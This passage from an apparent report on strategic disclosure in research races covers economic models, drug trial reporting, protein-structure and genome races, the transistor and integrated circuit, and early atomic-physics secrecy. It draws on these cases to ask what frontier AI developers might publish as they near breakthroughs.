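|---|---|---|
| Low | Not too strong | Always continues and publishes nothing, because no news would make the rival quit |
| Middling | Weak | Gives up after poor results, publishes fairly good ones, and hides very good ones unless little would leak |
| Middling | Strong | Always continues and publishes nothing, because the rival already assumes that it is continuing |
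| High | Not too weak | Gives up after poor results and publishes the rest, which makes the rival quit |

In the last case, when competition is strong, the rival may instead be so pessimistic that the leader can keep it out without publishing anything.

Silence can therefore frighten a rival, although economists often expect the reverse. Jansen (2005), in *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, shows that a firm may stay silent about a good result when disclosing it would also teach the rival something. This is an exception to the usual argument that a firm will disclose if everyone knows it has a result and it can easily prove what the result is, because silence would look like an admission that the result is bad.

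In Gill's race, a firm that finishes second still has something to sell, so the race is not winner-take-all. It comes closest when competition is so strong that two finished products leave both firms with almost nothing. The leader then publishes nothing if development costs no more than half the value of the best possible product. At higher costs, the leader could either publish or stay silent in the model. Although training a frontier model is expensive, what matters is the cost relative to the prize. If several developers each expect the prize to repay their costs even with rivals in the race, one more published result will not drive any of them out.

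### Publishing to block or shrink a patent

Defensive publication can narrow or rule out the patents that firms are racing to win, including the publishing firm's own. A patent office grants a patent only for something new and not obvious given what the public already knows, which lawyers call prior art. Publishing a finding adds it to the prior art.

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, show how a leader could still gain by publishing. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and each firm must spend 35 to stay in the race. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and the laggard 40%, so they expect profits of 25 and 5. The leader then publishes some of its research, which cuts the patent's value to 70 and raises the laggard's chance to 45%. The laggard can now expect only 31.5 from spending 35, so it quits. The leader wins the patent unopposed and makes a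 profit of 35, up from the 25 it expected before publishing.

The plan works only because the laggard was barely making a profit. If staying in the race cost the laggard 30 instead of 35, it would carry on, and the leader's expected profit would fall from 25 to 3.5.

In a second example, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning but believes it has a 60% chance. Publication corrects the mistake and the laggard leaves, even though what it learns raises its true chance to 30%. Lichtman and colleagues point out that the leader could instead give its rival a private demonstration, which would do less damage to the leader's own patent. The leader would need to publish only if it didn't know who its rivals were.

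A laggard can also gain by publishing, because the leader cannot stop it from using a finding that has become common property. Suppose publication would reduce the patent's value by 30 and let the laggard earn 6 from products the patent no longer covers. According to Lichtman and colleagues, the laggard gains only if its chance of winning the patent is below 20%, because at a higher chance its expected loss on the patent would exceed 6.

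They thought laggards would rarely manage this under the American law of 2000, which favoured the first inventor over the first to file. A leader who had already conceived the invention had a year after somebody else's publication to apply. Since 2013, American law has favoured the first inventor to file, so a rival's publication can now block a leader who has waited to file.

A laggard that still hopes to win has a different reason to publish, which is to delay the leader's patent. Kocourek describes Baker and Mezzetti's work as a study of how a firm can prevent or delay a rival's patent by adding to the prior art, and Gill lists a paper by Bar on the same strategy. If Birch's publication means that Alder's nearly finished invention no longer differs enough from what the public knows, Alder must improve it before it can get a patent. The longer race gives Birch more chances to catch up by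 luck. With one step left to Alder and two to Birch, Birch wins 25% of the time. If Birch's publication adds a step for both firms, Birch is still one step behind, but its chance of winning rises to 31.3%. If it adds three steps for both, Birch's chance rises to 36.3%.

However, Ponce (2007), in *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, points out that publishing lowers a rival's research costs as well as its chance of getting a patent. The laggard must therefore publish something that raises the standard for a patent without helping the leader meet it.

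Publishing in this way costs little. When Gill wrote in 2004, a commercial service called Research Disclosure charged $120 a page, and IBM had its own journal for the purpose. But the strategy is effective only where a patent is a large part of what the winner gains, which is rarely the case in frontier AI.

### Proving progress to investors

Gill cites a 1983 model by Bhattacharya and Ritter in which a firm discloses information to give financial markets a credible sign of its prospects. The firm accepts that rivals may learn something from the disclosure because it can then raise money more cheaply.

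Suppose the prize is 100, Alder is one step from finishing and Birch is two, and Alder needs 30 from investors to finish. With the money, Alder is worth 75. Investors who know nothing of its progress assume it is an average company worth 50, so they want 60% of it for their 30. The existing owners keep 40%, which is really worth 30. If Alder can prove its progress without leaking anything, investors will accept 40%, and the owners keep 60%, worth 45.

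Publishing the full method would also convince investors, but Birch would catch up and Alder would be worth only 50. Alder's owners would be left with 20, less than if they had said nothing. Proving Alder's progress is worthwhile here as long as it lowers the company's value by less than 15. A company that needs money near the finish therefore has good reason to publish test results and invite investors to a demonstration without revealing the method in either.

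### Early announcements, and whether rivals believe them

Companies often announce products long before they can sell them. Gill reports figures from Bayus and colleagues on 123 important new software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% launched at least six months after they were announced, and 22% at least a year after. Marketing scholars suspected that some of these announcements were meant to keep competitors away. For example, experts took Netscape's early announcement of electronic publishing software as a warning to Microsoft.

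Microsoft's competitors complained that it sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. Jansen notes that the judge in a 1994–95 American case against Microsoft recognised that early announcements could harm competition but did not restrict Microsoft's. Early announcements can also mislead investors. Apple's shareholders sued the company for fraud over the Lisa computer and its Twiggy disk drive, which Apple had announced early and delivered very late. The two sides settled out of court.

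An announcement can deter rivals only if making it would hurt a bluffing firm more than an honest one. Otherwise, a firm that is far behind can claim a breakthrough as easily as one that is nearly finished, and a sensible rival will ignore both. Gill describes a model by Bayus and colleagues in which a company faces antitrust penalties for missing its launch date. Only a company with low development costs would risk announcing an early date, so rivals can believe it.

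Technical detail can also make an announcement believable. Boeing announced the concept of its 7E7 airliner in December 2002, more than five years before the aircraft was due to enter service. In June 2003 it added that most of the structure would be composite, and named the materials. Gill suggests this could be an example of strategic disclosure. Rivals can check such details more easily than a bare promise, but can also learn from them. Jansen quotes Gertner's observation that a firm is unlikely to prove its low costs if the only proof is a secret its rival could use.

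A frontier developer can avoid some of this difficulty by letting the public use a finished model. Anyone can then test what the model does without learning how it was trained, although distillation remains a risk. A hidden capability is harder to prove, because the developer has to either publish evidence that outsiders cannot check or give an evaluator such as METR access and persuade rivals to trust the evaluator's report.

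## What have drug and biotech firms done as they neared success?

Outsiders can usually tell how close a new drug is to the market because it must go through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether to allow sales. Phase I checks safety, phase II tests whether the drug works in a few hundred patients, and phase III repeats the test in thousands. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) reports that about 32% of the projects that enter phase II go on to phase III, and 16% win American approval. Economists can therefore compare companies at different distances from approval, which is much harder in AI. But most of their research measures other things, such as how crowded a field is.

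A young biotech company selling shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus, but it has some choice about how much to say about its products. Guo, Lev and Zhou (2004), in *Competitive Costs of Disclosure by Biotech IPOs*, measured how much product information these prospectuses contained. They found that the amount depended on how far the products had got in development, whether patents protected them, and whether venture capital firms had invested in the company.

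Companies also disclosed less when their existing owners kept a larger share of the stock. Owners who keep their shares already show investors they are confident, so they have less need to prove it with details a rival could read. When companies disclosed more, the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower and the share price was steadier, both signs that investors were better informed.

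A drug's stage of development directly measures how close it is to approval. But Guo and colleagues compared different companies when each was raising money, rather than following individual companies as they neared approval. Companies closer to approval also tend to be better protected, since a company with a drug in late trials has had years to obtain patents.

### What rivals learn from a failed trial

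When a company drops a drug, its rivals have a reason to continue, because they face one fewer competitor, and a reason to quit, because they have evidence that the biological idea behind the drug may be wrong. To find out which matters more, Krieger followed 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. Krieger compared how often companies ended projects in the two quarters after a competitor's failure with how often companies ended similar projects when they had received no such news.

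| What the failed drug had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies ended their projects |
|---|---|
| Disease and biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Biological mechanism only | Up 17% |
| Disease only | No significant change |

On average, companies reacted more to what they learned about the science from a competitor's failure than to having one fewer competitor. But in diseases with few competitors, companies became less likely to quit after a rival failed with a different mechanism.

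Companies can react quickly to news that a competitor's drug has failed. In the spring of 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own drug, which worked on the same enzyme, and cited epacadostat's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of a similar drug that it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal. Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from competitors' failures, they would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, or 3.7% more, and that such news redirected over $2 billion of research spending.

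This is the reverse of Choi's model, in which one firm's success encourages the other. An AI developer that reported a failed approach would likewise save its rivals money, so it has a commercial reason to keep quiet about failures as well as successes.

Krieger mainly measures how closely a rival's project resembles the company's own, but one test looks at how close the company is to finishing. Companies with drugs in phase III (3,195 projects) did not react when a competitor failed in phase II. Krieger attributes this to their having evidence of their own and relying less on anyone else's. However, a phase II failure is weak evidence about a drug that has already passed phase II, so the test cannot show that companies near the finish ignore rivals in general. It also measures how companies react to disclosure, not what they disclose themselves.

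Publishing failures can backfire in a winner-take-all race. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2021) models two firms deciding when to invest in the same uncertain project. Suppose Alder and Birch are developing the same type of drug, which has an even chance of being sound. Launching costs 80% of what a sound drug would earn, so neither firm will launch until it is 80% confident. If the drug has a fatal flaw, each firm's own tests will find it after a year on average.

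If each firm sees the other's failures, two sets of tests without bad news make both firms 80% confident after about eight months that there is no flaw. Neither waits longer, because the other would launch first. If failures stay private, Alder can't take Birch's silence as good news, since Birch may already have found the flaw and given up. Alder has to rely on its own tests and waits more than sixteen months. Publishing failures therefore brings the launch forward but doesn't change the share of launched drugs that turn out to be flawed, which is one in five in both cases.

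That is bad for the public if flawed drugs harm patients more than they hurt the firms financially, although sound drugs also arrive sooner. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that governments should first make the race less winner-take-all and only then require firms to publish failures.

### Results that companies keep to themselves

A company can announce that it has stopped a project and still withhold the trial's results. Since 2007, American law has required most companies to report trial results, normally within a year of completion. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) examined 147,413 trial-disease pairs from phase II and III trials that began from 2007 and ended by 2019. Only about 30% of the pairs had results in the public registry within two years.

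Kao then looked at what happened after the regulator approved a competitor's important new drug. Companies can't predict the exact date of an approval, so it works as a sudden increase in competition. Afterwards, companies working on the same disease were 13% less likely to report their results, a fall of about five percentage points. The published version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, gives the same figure. The decline was similar for drugs that went on to the next stage and for drugs that companies abandoned, so companies were hiding good results as well as bad ones, as the leader does in some of Gill's cases.

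The approval of a rival's drug changes how much competition a company faces, but not how close it is to getting its own drug approved. Kao also found that the link between competition and silence was stronger in phase II than in phase III. So when competition was strong, companies further from approval were more secretive, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the coin-toss race. This is only a correlation, and phase III trials differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

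Chandrika Rathee found that drug companies tend to report results on the registry sooner when competition intensifies, according to *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures*, a news item from the Rotterdam School of Management, whereas Kao found that the companies that do report take longer. The two findings are hard to reconcile, so it would be unwise to treat Kao's 13% as a general rule for drug companies.

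### Racing to publish the shape of a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and credit goes mainly to whoever publishes a shape first. Most work in universities, but they face some of the same choices as companies. Before a journal publishes a structure, the team must upload it to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. Researchers can later use the archive to find teams that had worked out the same protein's shape without knowing about each other.

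Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017. The paper published second received 21% fewer citations than it would otherwise have had and was about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

Scientists expected much worse. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent put the loss of citations at 59% and the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when the archive suggests about 3%. Four in five said they rarely or never share findings before a journal publishes them. If they hold back partly because they overestimate these risks, some of that secrecy protects very little.

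Hill and Stein also found that teams that lost after running their experiments but before uploading a structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after uploading. They used the extra time to add structures and analysis. They often used the winner's published structure to help solve their own, but this help came only after the winner had received the credit.

Competition also lowered the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein compared 20,434 structures by how many citations a scientist could have expected before starting. Projects near the top of the range were 60% more likely to end in a race than those near the bottom. Teams finished the top projects more than two months faster, but the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality on technical measures such as how well the proposed shape fitted the experimental data.

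Hill and Stein checked whether the structures of important proteins might be worse because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide range of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups' work, the link between a protein's importance and the poor quality of its structure was weaker, which suggests that racing causes at least part of the problem. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed.

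Neither study follows disclosure as a project nears completion. The first compares winners with losers when both have almost finished, so it is about closeness to a rival, and the second measures the strength of competition. Under the archive's rules, however, teams keep their data secret until the very end and then release it in full, because they win the prize by publishing. Bell's patent filing worked the same way, and so does an AI company's announcement of a mathematical proof.

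### The race for the human genome

In the 1990s, two competitors with opposite disclosure policies set out to sequence all human DNA. One, the Human Genome Project, was an international effort funded by governments and charities. Its leaders agreed at a 1996 meeting in Bermuda that its laboratories would put new stretches of sequence longer than about a thousand letters online, preferably within 24 hours. They wanted the genome to stay in the public domain, so the Bermuda rules were partly defensive publication.

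In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and an equipment maker announced a private company, soon named Celera, that planned to sequence the human genome in about three years. The public Human Genome Project had been aiming for 2005. Within months it moved its target to 2003 and added plans for an earlier rough draft. Celera's announcement led the public project to speed up, although a public body could not simply have dropped out. The two sides presented their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

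Celera could download the public project's data as it appeared and combined those data with its own in the genome it published, but the public project got no such help from Celera. Anyone could read Celera's paper, but the company kept the sequence on its own website. Academics could download a limited amount for free if they agreed not to pass it on, while companies needed a licence for commercial use. These restrictions mattered less as the public project sequenced the same genes, and by 2003 the public project had caught up.

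In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that only Celera had sequenced at first with genes that were public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30%, even though the restrictions lasted two years at most.

Patents did not have the same effect. Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) and found no important difference, on average, in the research that followed. One likely reason is that a patent makes the sequence public, whereas Celera's terms limited who could see and share it.

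These two studies measure the effects of restricted access, not the effects of closeness to success. The genome race is more informative on that point because both competitors were about equally close to finishing in June 2000. The public project released all its data, while Celera restricted its data because it planned to sell access. Their sources of income explain this difference better than how close they were to finishing.

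### Protection that drug companies have and AI developers lack

Drug companies often announce late-stage results in detail, but by then a rival can do little with the information, so these announcements are weak evidence that firms become more open as they near success. Kao notes that companies have strong reasons to patent the drug itself before any human trials begin. In the United States, a new conventional drug also gets at least five years of regulatory exclusivity, and a new biological drug twelve, during which a copy cannot win approval by relying on the original company's trials. A rival developing a similar drug would need years of trials of its own.

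In the coin-toss race, Alder hid its method when it was one step from the end and one step ahead, because it would have lost 25 by publishing and gained only 12. If a patent would stop Birch from using the method four times out of five, the expected loss falls to 5 and Alder publishes. Any patent that works more than 52% of the time is enough to make Alder publish at every stage of the race.

Where protection is incomplete, drug companies behave more like Alder without a patent. They usually patent particular uses of a drug later than the drug itself, and may base those patents on trial data. If a company publishes the data first, a rival could use it as prior art to challenge the later patent. Kao finds that companies in competitive markets are more likely to delay their results for this reason. This may help explain why companies facing more competition disclose less in phase II, when they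 may still have uses to patent.

Companies also have reasons besides protection to be more open late in development. To get a drug approved, a company must give its trial data to the regulator, which publishes summaries after approval. Doctors also want evidence before they prescribe the drug. To isolate the effect of closeness, a researcher would have to compare companies at the same stage with and without these protections and obligations. Guo and colleagues come nearest to this comparison, since they examine both stage and patents.

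A frontier developer can rarely rely on a patent to protect a training method, and no regulator keeps imitators off the market for five years. Copying is also faster, since open-weight models follow the closed frontier within months, less time than a single drug trial often takes. The openness of drug companies near approval is therefore poor evidence that AI developers will publish their methods near a breakthrough.

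The comparison works better for other kinds of disclosure. Rivals learn from a late-stage trial report that a drug works and how well, while the method for making it is already public in the patent. The closest equivalent in AI is a set of test scores, which customers want for much the same reason that doctors want trial results. Drug companies' experience thus gives some reason to expect AI developers to keep publishing scores as they near a breakthrough, but not the methods behind them.

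Patents do even less to encourage companies to disclose dangers. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of heart-related side effects, after 80 million patients had used it. According to Kao, trials had shown Merck years earlier that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, but Merck withheld the findings because it feared Vioxx would compare badly with Celebrex, Pfizer's competing drug. After the withdrawal, Pfizer halted its existing Celebrex trials and began testing the drug's safety, which it could have done sooner had Merck disclosed its findings. A patent on Vioxx could protect Merck from copying, but not from doctors switching to Celebrex. An AI developer that finds a danger in its best-selling model faces the same risk of losing customers, however well the law protects its methods.

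## What have chipmakers done as they neared success?

The inventors of the transistor and the integrated circuit kept dated laboratory notebooks, so historians can tell almost to the day when each team had a working device and compare that date with what its company was telling outsiders.

### Six months of silence about the transistor

A transistor uses a small piece of semiconductor, such as germanium or silicon, to amplify an electrical signal or switch it on and off. Earlier radios and computers used vacuum tubes, which were bulky and fragile and consumed a lot of power. In 1945 Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, set up a group under the physicist William Shockley to build a solid-state amplifier.

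Shockley's first design failed. In March 1946 his colleague John Bardeen worked out that electrons trapped at the semiconductor's surface had blocked the electric field meant to control the current. This was an interim breakthrough, because the group now knew what it had to overcome. Bell Labs published the theory in 1947, although it also explained some odd measurements by physicists at Purdue University.

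The group became more guarded once it had something that worked. On 21 November 1947, less than a month before inventing the transistor, Bardeen and Walter Brattain built a crude amplifier that ran only at low frequencies. In *Walter Brattain*, a 1974 interview for the American Institute of Physics, Brattain recalled telling his car pool about the amplifier that evening and swearing them all to secrecy the next evening.

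*Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) dates the first working transistor to 16 December 1947. Bell Labs kept it secret for six months while its lawyers drafted patent applications. Many people inside the company knew about it and used "surface states", the name of Bardeen's published theory, as its code name.

Bardeen and Brattain worried most about the Purdue group. *A Case Study in Serendipity* (Bray, 1997) describes how close that group came to inventing the transistor. As a graduate student at Purdue, Bray had found that the resistance of germanium near a metal contact was 10 to 100 times lower than it should have been. The contact was injecting positive charges into the germanium, as the first transistor did, but Bray understood this only after Bell Labs published.

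In late January 1948 Brattain met Seymour Benzer, another member of the Purdue group, at a physics conference in New York. Benzer suggested somebody should place a second contact close to the first and measure the voltage around it. Bardeen and Brattain had already done that experiment, and their transistor consisted of two contacts close together on germanium. Brattain said it might be a very good experiment and walked away.

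Purdue was thus perhaps one insight away from inventing the transistor, and it already had some of the necessary data. If Benzer and Bray had heard only that germanium could amplify a signal, they might have gone back to their own measurements and found the method in them. Bell Labs therefore had reason to hide even the fact that it had succeeded.

Purdue was much more open than Bell Labs. It circulated the final report of its wartime research widely and discussed its results with visitors from Bell Labs. On 8 December, eight days before the transistor worked, Bardeen and Brattain switched from silicon to a type of germanium that Purdue had developed. Bell Labs, like the more secretive competitor in the genome race, benefited from what its rival shared.

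Waiting was risky for Bell Labs too. Bray attributes the six-month delay to the secrecy the patent applications required, and writes that Bardeen and Brattain feared Purdue would publish first. Bell Labs filed its first four applications on 26 February and announced the invention four months later.

Meanwhile, Shockley had played no direct part in the December invention, but on 23 January 1948 he sketched a better design called the junction transistor. He showed it only to an assistant. On 18 February a colleague, John Shive, told a meeting about an experiment in which charges travelled through the body of the germanium, as Shockley's design required. Shockley immediately presented the design. Riordan and Hoddeson consider whether Shockley had feared that Bardeen and Brattain would publish first, but think it more likely that he had been waiting for evidence like Shive's. Once everyone there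 had seen that evidence, Shockley could not have kept the idea to himself for much longer.

Bell Labs showed the transistor to military officers on 23 June, a week before the public announcement. According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), research director Ralph Bown did not ask for permission to go public, so that the officers would have to raise the question of classification themselves, and none did. But Brattain recalled in the AIP interview that the military soon reported similar work in one of its own laboratories and wanted to share the announcement. Bown and Shockley hurried to the Washington area, where Shockley showed that the other device was nothing like a transistor.

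Bardeen and Brattain sent their papers to a journal on 25 June, and Bell Labs applied for a patent on Shockley's design the next day. Bell Labs announced the transistor at a press conference on 30 June. This sequence suggests that the timing of the announcement depended on finishing the patent work rather than on anything Purdue had published.

### What Bell Labs gave away and what it sold

At the press conference, reporters listened to a radio that ran on transistors. PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999) recounts that the *Physical Review* had published three short papers on the research by the middle of July. Bell Labs therefore disclosed the principle behind the device as well as its success. Over the next two years or so, it also distributed more than 300 transistors, many of them free to universities. Scientists there could test the device without knowing how to manufacture it.

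Bell Labs was slower to share its manufacturing methods. In September 1951 it invited about 300 scientists and engineers to a symposium, and PBS's *Sharing the Technology* (1999) reports that they left with a good sense of what transistors could do but little idea of how to build one. To learn how, companies had to buy a $25,000 licence. A Hughes Aircraft engineer who attended recalls in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell Labs saved its processing secrets for patent licensees.

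Those companies sent more than 100 people to a second symposium in April 1952. They spent over a week learning to make transistors and toured a factory in Pennsylvania. PBS counts 26 companies, while the Computer History Museum's *1952* counts 40, including Texas Instruments and Sony, which were then small. Bell Labs also revealed a method of purifying germanium that it had kept secret for almost two years.

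The museum credits the engineer Jack Morton with arguing that Bell Labs and AT&T would benefit from other companies' improvements. AT&T also faced an antitrust suit, which ended in a 1956 decree requiring it to license its technology. PBS reports that Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, wanted to show before the decree that the company shared its inventions willingly.

AT&T had an unusual reason to share its transistor technology. It made its money from telephone service, so a better transistor from another company could improve its network. A frontier AI developer sells access to its own models, so a rival's better model would take away customers. Bell's licensing programme is therefore a poor guide to what an AI company would choose to share.

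### The integrated circuit

By the late 1950s engineers were wiring thousands of transistors and other parts together, mostly by hand. An integrated circuit avoids much of this wiring by forming all the parts in one block of semiconductor. *The Monolithic Idea* (Reid, 1982) describes how Jack Kilby, a new engineer at Texas Instruments, sketched one on 24 July 1958 while most colleagues were on holiday. Kilby's managers agreed to build a model but did not treat it as a high priority.

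Kilby had a working circuit that September. The Computer History Museum's *1958* gives the later dates, which the table compares with those for the transistor.

| Event | Transistor, Bell Labs | Integrated circuit, Texas Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| First working device | 16 December 1947 | 12 September 1958 |
| First patent application | 26 February 1948, after 72 days | 6 February 1959, after 147 days |
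| Public announcement | 30 June 1948, after 197 days | March 1959, after about six months |
| Inventor's technical article | July 1948 | August 1959 |

The Texas Instruments patent application shows signs of haste. Its drawings connected the parts with wires that arched above the chip, and IEEE Spectrum's *July 1958* notes that Kilby knew this arrangement would not work. Alexander Graham Bell had also filed for the telephone before finishing it. But Texas Instruments had a working circuit for almost five months before it filed, so any rush to file began late.

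On 23 January 1959, two weeks before the filing, Robert Noyce of rival Fairchild Semiconductor independently wrote down a plan for making several devices on one piece of silicon and connecting them during manufacture. Fairchild applied for a patent that July. The two companies fought over the rights until 1966, when they agreed to license each other's patents.

There is some doubt about the February filing date. The historian Arjun Saxena could not confirm it in the patent office's archives, which hold a version received on 6 May, and he suggests the office lost the original. If the May version was the first, Texas Instruments announced the circuit before applying for its main patent, and the transistor is the only clear case of a company filing before it announced.

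### Secrecy and patents used together

Bell Labs kept its invention secret until it had applied for patents, then relied on patents to protect the principle and kept the manufacturing methods secret. Other firms also rely heavily on secrecy, and use it more widely than patents. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) cites surveys by Levin and colleagues, by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, and by Arundel, in which secrecy ranks at or near the top of the methods firms use to protect inventions.

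This kind of ranking can't show when in a project a firm relies on each method. A company that answers "secrecy" may mean that it never publishes, or that it says nothing until it has filed for a patent. Firms also use patents for purposes other than keeping others out. Angenendt and Ganglmair credit Hall and Ziedonis, who studied semiconductor companies, with the explanation that patents can strengthen a firm's position in licence negotiations. The settlement between Texas Instruments and Fairchild is an example, since each company had something the other needed.

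IBM also published findings that it could have kept secret, using its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin* for defensive publication. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill reports an estimate by Baker and Mezzetti that one in six of the patents IBM received from 1996 to 2001 cited earlier disclosures in the bulletin. IBM was therefore publishing in fields where it went on inventing, and its disclosures did not stop it from winning those patents.

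The estimate covers all of IBM's patents, not just those on chips. It also leaves out patents that IBM failed to get, or did not seek, because its own bulletin had already disclosed too much. A citation doesn't show how close IBM was to the later invention when it published the earlier finding. IBM may have published minor results and held back the important ones, or published only after it had moved on to something better.

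### Announcing a patent application nobody can read yet

Patent offices usually keep an application secret for 18 months. During that time a company can announce that it has applied without revealing the technical details. In September 2015, for instance, PyroGenesis Canada announced an application for a one-step process that used a plasma arc to make high-purity silicon from silica. Competitors learned what the process achieved and that it used a plasma arc, but not how to reproduce it.

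Angenendt and Ganglmair model how such an announcement affects a follower that hasn't decided whether to do its own research. Suppose that research would cost Birch 10. Success would be worth 30 to Birch if Alder had no comparable technology, but only 15 if Alder did, because Birch would face a competitor and might have to pay for a licence. Birch thinks there is a 50% chance that Alder has succeeded, and at first doesn't treat Alder's silence as evidence either way.

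| How the two firms' research is related | Birch's chance of success if Alder failed | Birch's chance of success if Alder succeeded | Birch's expected return if Alder is silent | Birch's expected return if Alder announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 50% | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| Similar | 20% | 80% | 9 | 12 |

If the projects are unrelated, Birch will do the research unless Alder announces a success. If they are similar, Alder's success is good evidence that Birch's approach will work too, so Birch will do the research only if Alder announces one. The same announcement can therefore deter Birch or prompt it to do the research, even though it reveals no technical details.

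An announcement can also change how Birch competes before it finishes its research. In some industries, a company that learns its rival has become stronger cuts production, which helps the rival. Economists call this competition in strategic substitutes. In other industries, the company cuts its prices, which hurts the rival. This is competition in strategic complements. Alder gains more from announcing under strategic substitutes.

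To test the model, Angenendt and Ganglmair searched American press releases from 2015 to 2021 and found 1,797 in which companies announced pending patent applications. They used the quarterly sales and profits of listed companies to estimate whether each industry's competition involved strategic substitutes or strategic complements. At least one company made an announcement in 35.2% of the 159 industries with strategic substitutes and 29.8% of the 151 with strategic complements.

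With so few industries, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The regression gives stronger support because it uses the share of companies in each industry that fit each pattern, and controls for the number of very small firms, which often announce patents to attract investors. The estimated odds of any announcement would be about a fifth as high in an industry where every company fitted the pattern of strategic complements as in one where every company fitted the opposite pattern.

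Announcements were also rarer in industries whose companies described their products in similar terms. Angenendt and Ganglmair treat similar descriptions as a sign of similar research, so the result fits the model. But companies with similar products also compete for the same customers and may keep quiet for that reason.

Angenendt and Ganglmair cite Glaeser and Landsman (2021) to support the idea that announcing a pending patent can deter a follower. They add that earlier research on voluntary disclosure, including that study, typically considered the intensity of competition but not its type. They compare industries, so their results cannot show whether any particular announcement made a rival give up. The results also cannot show how disclosure changes as a project nears success, because every company in the sample already had an invention to patent.

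Frontier developers train similar AI systems by similar methods, so in this theoretical model an announcement without details from one of them would be more likely to encourage its rivals than to deter them. OpenAI's decision to start work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing of a breakthrough elsewhere is consistent with this.

### What the famous cases leave out

The transistor and the integrated circuit are famous because they succeeded, so they may give a misleading picture of how companies usually behave. In March 1958, four months before Kilby's sketch, RCA announced an experimental single-chip shift register, a circuit that stores and moves digits, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Integrated Circuit*. Researchers at Bell Labs, IBM and elsewhere also put several components on one chip in those years, but none of these projects produced a general way to build circuits.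 Histories of successful inventions can leave out companies like RCA, which announced early but did not win. Companies that kept quiet and then failed are even harder to find because they had no reason to announce their work.

The two successes followed slightly different patterns. Bell Labs announced the transistor and published the physics, but held back manufacturing methods until 1952, when it shared them with companies that had paid. Texas Instruments also announced its success before publishing a technical article, but the dates alone do not show that it deliberately withheld a method. In a clearer modern case, PyroGenesis announced an invention in a press release and kept the details to itself.

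Most of the silence also came after the inventors had succeeded. From December 1947 Bell Labs had a working transistor and was waiting for its lawyers. The best evidence from before that is that Bell Labs published Bardeen's theory when it had no working amplifier, but Brattain swore the car pool to secrecy when it had a crude one. The coin-toss race predicts this change, but the evidence comes from one project, and Bell Labs would have had a reason to keep a patentable device secret however many steps remained.

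Bell Labs could safely publish the physics because it had applied for patents on the device. A frontier developer without patent protection has reason to withhold both the principle and the details of a new training method.

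## What do weapons programmes hide, and when do they reveal it?

Bell Labs showed the transistor to military officers a week before it told the press, and none of them asked to classify it. Governments are more secretive about an invention they expect to decide a war, because their advantage may disappear once the enemy learns of it. A patent won't stop an enemy from copying a weapon, but a state can forbid its scientists to talk about it and imprison those who do.

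### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

The secrecy around the atomic bomb began with physicists rather than governments. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons that break up others. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that Szilard patented the idea in Britain to gain some control over its use, then persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien. They also suspected him of wanting money because he had taken out a patent.

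News that uranium nuclei could split, or fission, reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, urged physicists at Columbia University to keep their work on it secret. Enrico Fermi, the most eminent of them, answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning Columbia's fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks. In March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

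The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, but Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have the *Physical Review* delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them while cooperating laboratories exchanged manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it would work.

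Joliot refused. The French team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power would come sooner. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. The team also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees. If another laboratory published first, the French would lose the credit and might struggle to raise money for nuclear power research. They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French team's discovery, so it no longer seemed to be secret.

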